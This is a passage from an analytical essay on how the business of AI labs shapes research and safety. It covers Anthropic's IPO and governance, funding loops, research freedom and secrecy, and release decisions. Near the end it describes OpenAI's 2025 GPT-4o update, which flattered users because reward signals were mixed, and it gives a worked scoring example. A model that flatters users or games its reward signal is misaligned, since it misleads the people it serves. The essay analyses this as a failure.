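| 19 November | Closing price of just over $97 | About $1.75 trillion |

*AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (The Irish Times, 2026) gives the forecasts, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) gives the value at the offer price, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives the closing price. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion that day.

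These prices followed sales fairly closely. When Anthropic announced the February investment, it said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so investors paid about 27 times annual sales. In the third quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year, and the offer price was about 22 times that. The company's value had roughly quadrupled, but its revenue had grown even more. If investors had been paying mainly for a distant promise, there would have been less reason for the price to rise with revenue. Two dates are not much evidence, but they suggest that deep hype explains OpenAI in 2019 better than it explains Anthropic in 2026.

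The blogger John Gruber disagrees. Commenting on a draft of the prospectus, Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, argues that the offering makes sense only to someone who believes Anthropic is about to win a race to a godlike superintelligence. A rough calculation shows what a buyer really has to believe. Suppose that within a few years Anthropic's revenue reaches $300 billion a year, a quarter of this is profit, and investors are willing to pay 20 times the profit:

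$300 billion × 25% × 20 = $1.5 trillion

That requires sales of more than four times the third-quarter rate. Few companies have ever sold so much in a year, and a buyer who wants a good return must hope for even more. Still, Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, and it would not need a godlike AI to grow another fourfold. Gruber is right that the price depends on a large promise, but that promise is largely about sales, which investors can check every three months.

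### What the prospectus says about mission and profit

Anthropic also told investors that it would not always put them first. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, the company explains that as a public benefit corporation it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

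The voting rules make it hard for the public to change this balance. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company organised by the founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Members of the public get one vote per share, so they could not outvote the founders even if they all agreed. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the founders are the most likely to decide what happens when the mission and profits conflict.

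The duty to balance lets directors accept lower profits for the sake of the mission but doesn't specify how much lower, or how to measure the benefit to humanity. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Twitter to show what the structure allows. Elon Musk offered so much for the company that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

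There is little experience with this structure among listed companies. Those that have it include Warby Parker, which sells glasses, and Lemonade, an insurer, and all of them are much smaller than Anthropic. A board that oversees glasses sales also rarely has to choose between revenue and the future of humanity. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology it sells. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus still plays down the danger, so that Anthropic can claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

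### How products pay for research

On the podcast Decoder on 26 October 2026, Nilay Patel asked the technology journalist Kevin Roose why a lab would spend so much effort selling software to businesses if its real aim is general AI. According to 林's summary, Roose replied that software sales pay for the computing and the researchers, and that models which are good at writing code can speed up AI research itself.

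A lab trains a model and sells it, mostly to companies that want help with programming and office work. It spends the revenue on computing and staff for the next model. Its researchers use the same coding tools that customers buy, so they finish that model sooner, and the lab can sell it for more money.

Developing models slightly faster can greatly increase a lab's revenue. Suppose a lab needs twelve months to develop a model, and each new model raises its revenue by half. Three models in three years would multiply revenue by 1.5³, or about 3.4. If coding tools cut development to nine months, the lab could finish four models in that time, and revenue would grow by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5.1.

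Anthropic's public statements give some evidence that the loop exists. According to The Next Web, the company disclosed that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's own software. Anthropic also tells investors in its prospectus that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

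However, the share of code a model writes doesn't show how much time it saves. Suppose researchers spend six of the twelve months writing code, and six choosing experiments, waiting for training runs and interpreting the results. Tools that double the speed of coding would then save three months, and even tools that wrote all the code instantly would save only six. According to Anthropic's own account of its research, which 林 also describes, Claude can rewrite a program repeatedly and check the results once a researcher has set the goal, but it is still clearly weaker at choosing which goals are worth pursuing. The loop will run much faster if Claude gets better at choosing goals.

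Roose's argument also leaves open whether a lab sells software to fund general AI or pursues general AI to sell better software. Either kind of lab would put its revenue into the next model, so their accounts would look much the same until the two aims required different spending.

### Where the loop can break

The loop works only if customers pay more for each new model, and competition can prevent that. Suppose a new model leads customers to use a lab's services 50% more, but a competitor releases something just as good and the lab has to cut its prices by 30%. Revenue then grows by only 5%, because 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. Most of the benefit has gone to customers, even though research has not slowed.

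Anthropic has experienced a mild form of this. Its revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Contractual discounts and lower prices on new models cost it about $600 million, roughly a tenth of what it gained from higher usage. It also depends heavily on businesses that have good reason to compare prices. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of its revenue over the past year, and some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest.

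Slow growth becomes dangerous when a lab has already committed to spending revenue it expects to earn. Labs sign contracts for computing years ahead, because data centres take a long time to build and computing bought at short notice is expensive. Suppose a lab with annual revenue of $60 billion agrees to pay $80 billion a year for computing, starting in two years. If revenue grows by 50% a year, it will reach $135 billion by then, but if it grows by 5% a year, it will reach only $66 billion and the lab will not be able to cover the payments from sales.

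Anthropic's commitments come to about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September had given $518 billion for cloud, computing and infrastructure. At the end of September the company had $146.6 billion available, including a line of credit. It has since added another $81.3 billion, most of it from the share offering. Together these cover about a quarter of the commitments, so the rest must come from future customers, lenders or shareholders. The payments are spread over years, and Anthropic could try to resell computing it did not need. But if demand for AI fell generally, its competitors would be trying to do the same.

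OpenAI is less able to withstand disappointing results because it is still losing money on its operations. It has signed large computing deals on the assumption that it will eventually earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year. According to The Next Web, the performance of suppliers such as Nvidia and Oracle depends on OpenAI meeting those commitments, so a shortfall at one lab could make it harder for the others to borrow or to get hardware on good terms.

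Shareholders can also interrupt the loop by asking for profits before the research has paid off. They cannot vote Anthropic's founders out, but they can sell their shares. A lower share price would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduce the value of the shares it uses to attract researchers. This pressure may also affect safety decisions. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. OpenAI may not face such shareholders for some time, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in October that its share offering was now expected in 2027.

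### Labs with nothing to sell

A lab can avoid these troubles by having no products at all. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and announced that the company would work on nothing else until it had built its first product, a safe superintelligence. Investors gave it $1 billion that September and about $2 billion more in April 2025, when they reportedly valued it at $32 billion. Because the company had no revenue on which to base a valuation, investors had to rely on the founders' reputations and on a chance of success that nobody could verify. In a podcast interview in November 2025, Sutskever said that the company was concentrating on research and that the answer to how it would make money would reveal itself. Altman had said much the same about OpenAI six years earlier.

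Such a lab has no customers to lose or quarterly results to defend, but it can't spend on the same scale. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $190 million a day. At that rate, the $3 billion that Safe Superintelligence had raised by 2025 would have lasted 16 days. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Anthropic spends much of its money on serving customers, and a small lab that found a better method might not need to spend as much. But if the lab needs more money before then, it has no sales to show investors and must ask them to believe in the same promise again, probably at a higher price.

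Other labs that began this way soon started selling products. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 before it had a product. That October it released a service for customising models. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and earned its first revenue in 2023.

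## Which research gets done, and what gets published

A lab that sells products can direct its researchers towards whatever will sell next, while a university mostly lets them follow their own interests. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) worked out when each arrangement is better. They mainly had new drugs in mind, but their theory also helps explain what has happened at companies trying to build general AI.

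### Freedom first, direction later

Aghion and colleagues treat an invention as a chain of stages. Each stage refines the idea further, and nobody earns anything until the last one succeeds. At every stage, a researcher can do the work that might take the idea forward or other work that he may find more interesting. A university promises to leave that choice to him, but a firm can't credibly do so because its owner will want him to do the useful work once he is hired. Researchers value the choice, so a firm must pay them extra to give it up.

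Let V be the value of completing a stage, p the chance that useful work will complete it, and α the chance that a free researcher prefers the useful work. If w is the ordinary wage and d is the extra pay for accepting direction, the expected gain from a stage is:

Free researcher: α × p × V − w

Directed researcher: p × V − w − d

Direction is better when the extra chance of success, (1 − α) × p, multiplied by the value of success, V, is greater than the extra pay, d.

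Suppose the finished invention is worth 100 and useful work succeeds half the time. A researcher who is free to choose does the useful work 40% of the time. The wage is 1, and directing the researcher costs 5 more. The calculation starts with the last stage, because completing any earlier stage is worth only as much as the stage that follows it.

| Stage | Value of completing it | Directed researcher | Free researcher | Better choice |
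|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 100 | 44 | 19 | Direction |
| Second from last | 44 | 16 | 7.8 | Direction |
| Third from last | 16 | 2 | 2.2 | Freedom |
| Fourth from last | 2.2 | −4.9 | −0.56 | Neither |

In the last stage, for example, directing researchers yields 0.5 × 100 − 6 = 44 and leaving them free yields 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 − 1 = 19. Success is worth so much by then that the extra pay for directed researchers hardly matters. Two stages earlier, success is worth so little that the lower pay of free researchers outweighs their distraction.

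Aghion and colleagues prove that universities should never take over from firms later in the same chain of research, even if a late stage is unusually hard. If a stage is so unlikely to succeed that directing researchers isn't worth paying for, then reaching that stage isn't worth much either, so directing them can't have been worth paying for earlier.

They also show that an invention is less likely to succeed if a firm takes over too soon. In their main example, an invention has eight stages, and each scientist working usefully has a 10% chance of completing a stage. The best plan leaves the first three stages to a university and gives the invention a 7.8% chance of success. If a firm takes over as soon as it can make any profit, after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%. The firm hires only about two scientists for the second stage because they are expensive. The example exaggerates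 the difference by assuming that academics cost nothing, but a smaller gap in pay would have the same kind of effect.

In another version of the theory, a researcher's distractions can also be valuable, because they sometimes lead to a new chain of inventions. If completing the first stage of a new chain would be worth 10, then with the numbers in the table, attempting that stage is worth 1 to a university (0.2 × 10 − 1) and −1 to a firm (0.5 × 10 − 6). The firm will therefore drop it, even though it is worth doing at a university.

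The theory has some support. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of biologists with several job offers, which found that jobs offering more freedom paid roughly 20 to 30% less. But the theory includes only researchers' pay as a cost, and AI research also needs a great deal of computing. If every stage in the table needed 4 units of computing, whether at a university or a firm, the last two stages would be worth 40 and 10, and direction would still be the better choice for both. The third from last, where freedom had been the better choice, would lose 3 at a university and 5 at a firm, so expensive computing removes the stage at which universities had the advantage.

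### Who has the computing

The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on computing to serve its users. Research, broadly defined, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so it includes a forecast for the last few months. It leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

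Research spending can cover anything from a new theory of learning to a way of making ChatGPT cheaper to run, so a company that spends three times as much on research as on its customers is not necessarily more like a laboratory than a business. Epoch AI later estimated that the final training runs of released models cost about $500 million, or 10% of the spending on research computing. The rest went to experimenting with larger models, producing artificial training data, basic research and other work, but outsiders cannot tell how much went to basic research.

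The balance may since have shifted towards customers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* projects that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* says that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Research would then have taken a little over half of a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. The comparison is rough because it combines a projection with a later estimate.

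Universities have nothing like these sums. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading conferences with at least one industry author grew more slowly, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Academics could still write papers, but they could no longer afford to build the systems that many of the papers were about. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the cost was pricing them out.

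More recent staffing figures suggest that the shift has continued. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, which tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies in August 2026. Hiring for these jobs had grown by 23% a year since 2022. The famous mathematical results of 2026 came largely from models that only company employees could use.

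### Moves towards ChatGPT and Gemini

Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to senior executives for computing "credits". According to people close to the company, cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), researchers who did not work on large language models often had their requests refused or received too little to test their ideas. OpenAI answered that using research in real products "strengthens our science" by giving researchers faster feedback.

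The teams that felt neglected included those behind Sora and DALL-E, which generate video and images and were also products, so this was not simply a case of a product pushing out research. OpenAI also had a scientific reason for its choice. According to The Decoder, Brockman told an interviewer that the company could see a clear path to AGI through text models and regarded Sora as "a different branch of the tech tree". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both doubt that language models alone will be enough to reach AGI.

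This disagreement shows another limit of Aghion and colleagues' theory. They assume that a firm's owner can find out which work is useful and then order people to do it. OpenAI has concentrated its researchers where they are most useful if Brockman is right about text models, but if LeCun is right, it has paid extra to make them all follow the wrong line of research. A university would waste more effort, though some of its researchers would probably be following the right line.

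Google DeepMind has changed more visibly. For years it gave its scientists academic freedom. Google's cash let them pursue distant goals without worrying much about revenue, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Their best-known success, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis and John Jumper a share of a Nobel Prize. In July 2026 the Financial Times found that DeepMind had reassigned most of AlphaFold's original authors within a year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific work, said that it used to organise research around single great problems but now also builds general Gemini-based systems to help scientists.

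A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." Aghion and colleagues' theory would predict this change. In one version, an owner has to put effort into understanding a project before she can direct it, and she works harder at this as the payoff approaches. A firm can therefore give its researchers university-like freedom for years, then start directing them once their work is nearly ready to sell. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's payoff looked much closer.

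The evidence is mixed. Some of AlphaFold's authors moved to scientific work on enzyme design, genomics and nuclear fusion rather than to office software. Zeki also found that DeepMind was gaining specialists in machine learning for science. Some of DeepMind's engineers think it has directed its staff too little. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro model missed three release deadlines, and three engineers told Fortune (2026) that the company had not made AI coding enough of a priority.

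Staff departures are just as hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left, and by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Many may have left because they missed their old freedom, but a quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, which also sell products. The chance to own shares in a company about to be listed on the stock market explains the departures at least as well.

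Other researchers have found investors to fund the research they choose. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 and founded Core Automation, which is looking for new ways for machines to learn, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Tworek thinks high pay discourages originality at the big labs because researchers who are afraid of losing it look for quick successes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. In Aghion and colleagues' theory, extra pay only compensates researchers for losing their freedom, but if Tworek is right, it also makes them less willing to use the freedom they still have.

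### Whether ChatGPT was a detour

In June 2024, François Chollet told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". His reasons were that OpenAI had caused the leading labs to stop publishing their best research, and that excitement about large language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He thought the field had moved faster in 2015, with far fewer people, because they were trying more kinds of ideas.

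Luck and money may well have set the field's course, as in Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' "goal lottery", but Chollet's estimate that ChatGPT delayed general AI by at least five years is a guess, since nobody can observe a world without ChatGPT. If the estimate is right, general AI can't arrive before November 2027, which people can check. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so without it general AI would have arrived after that date, and the delay adds at least five years. Anyone who thinks GPT-6 Astra is already general AI must therefore reject the estimate.

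Chollet's technical argument has had mixed success. He called language models an "off-ramp" from the path to AGI. His evidence was ARC, the first of his puzzle benchmarks, which was easy for people and hard for the models of the time. Mike Knoop, who launched a prize for it with him, expected it to take years to solve. A comment in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* reports that OpenAI's o3 model later scored about 76%, or 87% with more computing. The prize required 85%, and only openly published systems were eligible. Language models got further than he expected, but not simply by becoming larger. Models like o3 do much more work on each problem before they answer, and Chollet had said that the way forward was to combine deep learning with a search through possible solutions.

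John Schulman has made a narrower claim. He co-founded OpenAI, led the training work behind ChatGPT and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, a competitor. According to daily.dev's *ChatGPT co-inventor says chat models were never going to get us to AGI*, he argued in September 2026 that conversation and general intelligence are different abilities, so getting better at conversation does not automatically lead to general intelligence. His argument doesn't rule out getting there with language models trained for other things, such as solving problems or carrying out long tasks. Brockman could therefore accept it and still reject Chollet's claim about language models.

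In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Schulman also says that people greet each new model as AGI and find within about a month that it "starts to feel dumb". He thinks models still have poorer judgement than people in some areas and don't check their own work well enough, and that these weaknesses limit how useful their strengths are.

The usual reply to both men is that chat funded the research that followed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* traces the boom in AI computing to the users and revenue that followed ChatGPT. Nvidia's sales of AI chips more than quadrupled in 2023. Labs needed much of that computing to train later models to reason and act, so chat may have funded progress toward general AI even if it was not itself the route there.

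The earlier example shows how both sides might be right. Suppose completing the third stage from the end also produces a chatbot that earns 10. Completing that stage is now worth 26 instead of 16, so directing researchers yields 0.5 × 26 − 6 = 7 and leaving them free yields 0.2 × 26 − 1 = 4.2. The firm will start directing its researchers one stage sooner, which is Chollet's complaint. But the chatbot also makes some earlier, freer research worth paying for. Completing the preceding stage is now worth 7, so a free researcher there gains 0.2 × 7 − 1 = 0.4, whereas that stage lost money without the chatbot.

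This works only if the chatbot is a step toward general AI, which Chollet denies. Even if he is right, other approaches could have gained from the boom. For example, if they received 20% of $1 billion before it and 2% of $50 billion afterwards, their share would have fallen by 90%, but their funding would have risen from $200 million to $1 billion. But the number of gifted researchers can't grow fiftyfold in a few years, so Chollet's complaint is more convincing about people than about money.

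### Results without methods

Chollet also complained about secrecy. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Google had paid for the research, but its competitor OpenAI used the design to build ChatGPT, the first great success to come from it.

By April 2025 Google DeepMind had become much more careful about publishing research. The Financial Times spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one of them: "I cannot imagine us putting out the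 transformer papers for general use now." A former researcher told the Financial Times that the company now "cares more about product", according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. The vetting is more troubling than the six-month embargo, because it can stop a paper altogether rather than just delay it. Nolan writes that the rules made it especially hard to publish work that might expose weaknesses in the company's products, which is what customers and independent scientists would most like to read.

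Epoch AI's figures help explain the labs' secrecy. If only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went to the final training runs, most of the rest was used to work out what to do in them. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learned what works could get similar results for a fraction of the cost. Based on the 2024 figures, a complete account of OpenAI's methods might have saved a competitor as much as $4.5 billion. Secrecy also raises other labs' costs, because each has to repeat experiments that another has already done. Chollet says the big labs tried his puzzles, did badly and published nothing, so other researchers could not learn from their failures.

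Secrecy should also make it harder to hire scientists, who accept lower pay in jobs that encourage publication. Zeki suggests that the new rules made DeepMind less attractive, and the timing is consistent with that. But OpenAI and Anthropic keep many methods secret too, and both have been growing much faster than DeepMind.

Companies are more willing to publish results. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. An internal Claude model found the results, and the proofs are written in Lean. As with the Riemann hypothesis, outsiders can check the theorems but can't study the model that found them.

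OpenAI published a different kind of result eight days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict text they have not seen, in this case the company's own code. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If that probability rose to one half, its perplexity would fall to 2. Researchers usually plot the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which would fall from about 1.39 to 0.69.

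METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated from the record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. This is valuable to outsiders, who would otherwise not have known how much progress had sped up. But a falling curve doesn't show what the researchers changed, because better data, a new design or a larger computer could each produce the same curve.

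According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development that would use perplexity as a shared measure. Companies would have to share more than a perplexity curve, because perplexity depends on the text it is measured on, and no other lab can test its models on OpenAI's private code. They would need a common text that none of them had trained on, and probably an outsider to keep it.

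A company has good reasons to publish a theorem but keep the method secret. A proof about lattices attracts customers and recruits without helping competitors train better models.

### A "CERN for AI"

Some researchers want governments to build a public AI laboratory. Their usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 because none of them could easily afford such large machines alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed something similar for AI in 2017, and a network of European AI researchers, now called CAIRNE, has campaigned for it since 2018. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI research council that would pool resources in a similar way. The United States began a more modest effort that year, a National Science Foundation pilot programme that gives researchers access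 to computing from government agencies and companies.

Supporters of a public AI laboratory have a strong argument about publication. CERN's founding convention requires it to make its results generally available and forbids it to work for military purposes. An AI laboratory with the same publication rule could publish its methods and failed experiments as well as its successes. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* warns that a few companies could come to control the most advanced models and compete less in research. A public laboratory could also reduce that concentration.

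Cost is the obvious difficulty. CERN's annual budget is less than a twentieth of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to computing for 2026. A laboratory with CERN's budget could not keep up with the companies in training the largest models, but it could instead do the early research that firms neglect. In the example with expensive computing, that early stage made a loss of 3 at a university, and it would make the same loss if a government paid for it. The government would have to expect benefits worth more than 3 from what the example leaves out, such as new lines of research and results that everyone can use. The transformer suggests that it might well get them.

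Physicists also agree much more about what to build. Thousands of them can share one particle accelerator because they want to see the same collisions. AI researchers disagree about whether language models lead to general AI, and a single laboratory with a single plan could repeat the mistake that Chollet attributes to OpenAI. Openness is also dangerous, because a method that helps an academic build a powerful model also helps a criminal or a hostile government.

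Much would therefore depend on who decides how to use the computers. Aghion and colleagues define academic freedom as a researcher's right to choose her own projects and methods, but that right was of little use to the researchers at OpenAI who could not get enough credits. A public laboratory would have to turn down applications too. It could reserve some of its computing for unpopular ideas, or allocate some by lottery among all competent proposals, as a few science funders already do with grants.

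## How release and sale affect safety work

A company that sells AI must decide before each release whether the model is safe enough, and the executives who decide are also responsible for revenue. Some people think sales make AI safer, because customers find faults and switch to a competitor if the company ignores those faults. Others think sales give companies a reason to test too little and release too soon. Four decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025 and 2026 help test these views.

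### From finished model to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked updates to ChatGPT at the time. Staff used fixed sets of questions to measure the new version's mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced employees also talked to it at length to judge whether it behaved well, which they called "vibe checks". Safety tests covered requests from malicious users and questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also tested whether its most capable models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and asked people inside and outside the company to try to get past their safeguards. If the model did well, OpenAI released it to a small number of users and studied how they rated and used it.

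Only some of these tests could stop a release. A model could fail for giving too much help to malicious users, but the company used the tests for deception and hallucinations (confident false statements) mostly to track its progress.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for the most serious hazards: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

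At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can approve or reject. A safety committee of directors oversees those leaders and can halt a release, though *OpenAI Report Card* cites doubts about whether a handful of part-time directors can do this job. Seven experts who graded AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended removing the OpenAI leaders' power to override the advisory group. They found it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind except the top executives could stop a release. They gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each.

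Governments can also refuse to let a company offer a model. Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security.

The companies set most of the deadlines. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Its framework calls for tests that can keep up with frequent releases, along with occasional slower, deeper checks.

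### Why selling might make AI safer

Iterative deployment means releasing successive models in steps so that developers and society learn from real use. Its main advantage is the number of users. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it. In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each held one conversation in the first week, the fault would appear about 5,000 times, and somebody would probably report it.

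But by then it would have affected 5,000 people. That may be acceptable if the problem is that a model gives clumsy advice, but not if it helps people make biological weapons. OpenAI's framework applies its strictest rules to harms that people would feel at once or could not undo. A company can learn about these harms from real use only if it first sees warning signs in a weaker model or in a release to a few trusted users.

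Paying customers want reliability. A firm that uses a model for its accounts loses money when the model invents a figure, so it has good reason to pay more for one that doesn't. But customers have much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people, such as the victims of a fraud that a customer commits with the model's help. Public scrutiny and the threat of lawsuits can partly make up for this weaker demand.

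Some customers seem to reward restraint. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Publicity from the refusal may have increased downloads as much as customers' support for it did.

### Why selling might make AI more dangerous

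Users can also push companies to be less cautious. Someone whose harmless question is refused may move to a competitor, while the people a refusal protects are often not customers. Delaying a release for more testing also loses sales. If a new model would add 10% to Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion a year, each month of delay would cost the company about $570 million.

A company that delays a release for safety work may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but it dropped this promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research.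 The company now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but will not commit to following them if others don't. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause.

A simple example shows how much must be true for Anthropic's argument to hold. Suppose two labs are each about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a month of extra testing would halve that chance. The total risk is about 2% if neither lab waits, 1.5% if one waits, and 1% if both wait. One lab waiting alone therefore achieves half the reduction that both would achieve by waiting. It would achieve no reduction only if its waiting also raised the other lab's risk to about 1.5%.

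That could happen if the other lab gained enough money and researchers to build something more dangerous. Anthropic's policy gives no estimate of the size of this effect and states that the situation has not yet arisen. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies are to blame for the race because they spent years stalling regulation that would have bound them all.

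### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version's responses flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

According to OpenAI, in one stage of training the model writes answers and OpenAI scores them on several signals, including whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together, the changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

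Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The total score depends on how much weight the main signal has:

| Weight of main signal | Weight of users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

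If two changes each take ten points from the main signal's weight, the honest answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both. A team that tested the changes separately would miss the problem.

OpenAI could still have noticed the flattery before release. Some of its expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify flattery as the problem. But the model did well on a fixed set of tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' doubts and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

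OpenAI let a measure of customer satisfaction outweigh expert judgement, but a laboratory with nothing to sell might also ask users whether its model was helpful and believe their answers. The case is therefore weaker evidence that selling harms safety than it seems. In its account, OpenAI puts much of the blame on the lack of any test for flattery and does not mention sales targets or a competitor's release.

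That absence is hard to excuse, though, because OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published guide to model behavior discourages it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet added it to its pre-release checks.

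Iterative deployment worked in one respect, because OpenAI saw the fault within days and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking future releases. But its testers had already sensed that something was wrong, so OpenAI could have investigated before releasing the update to everyone.

### What companies publish about safety

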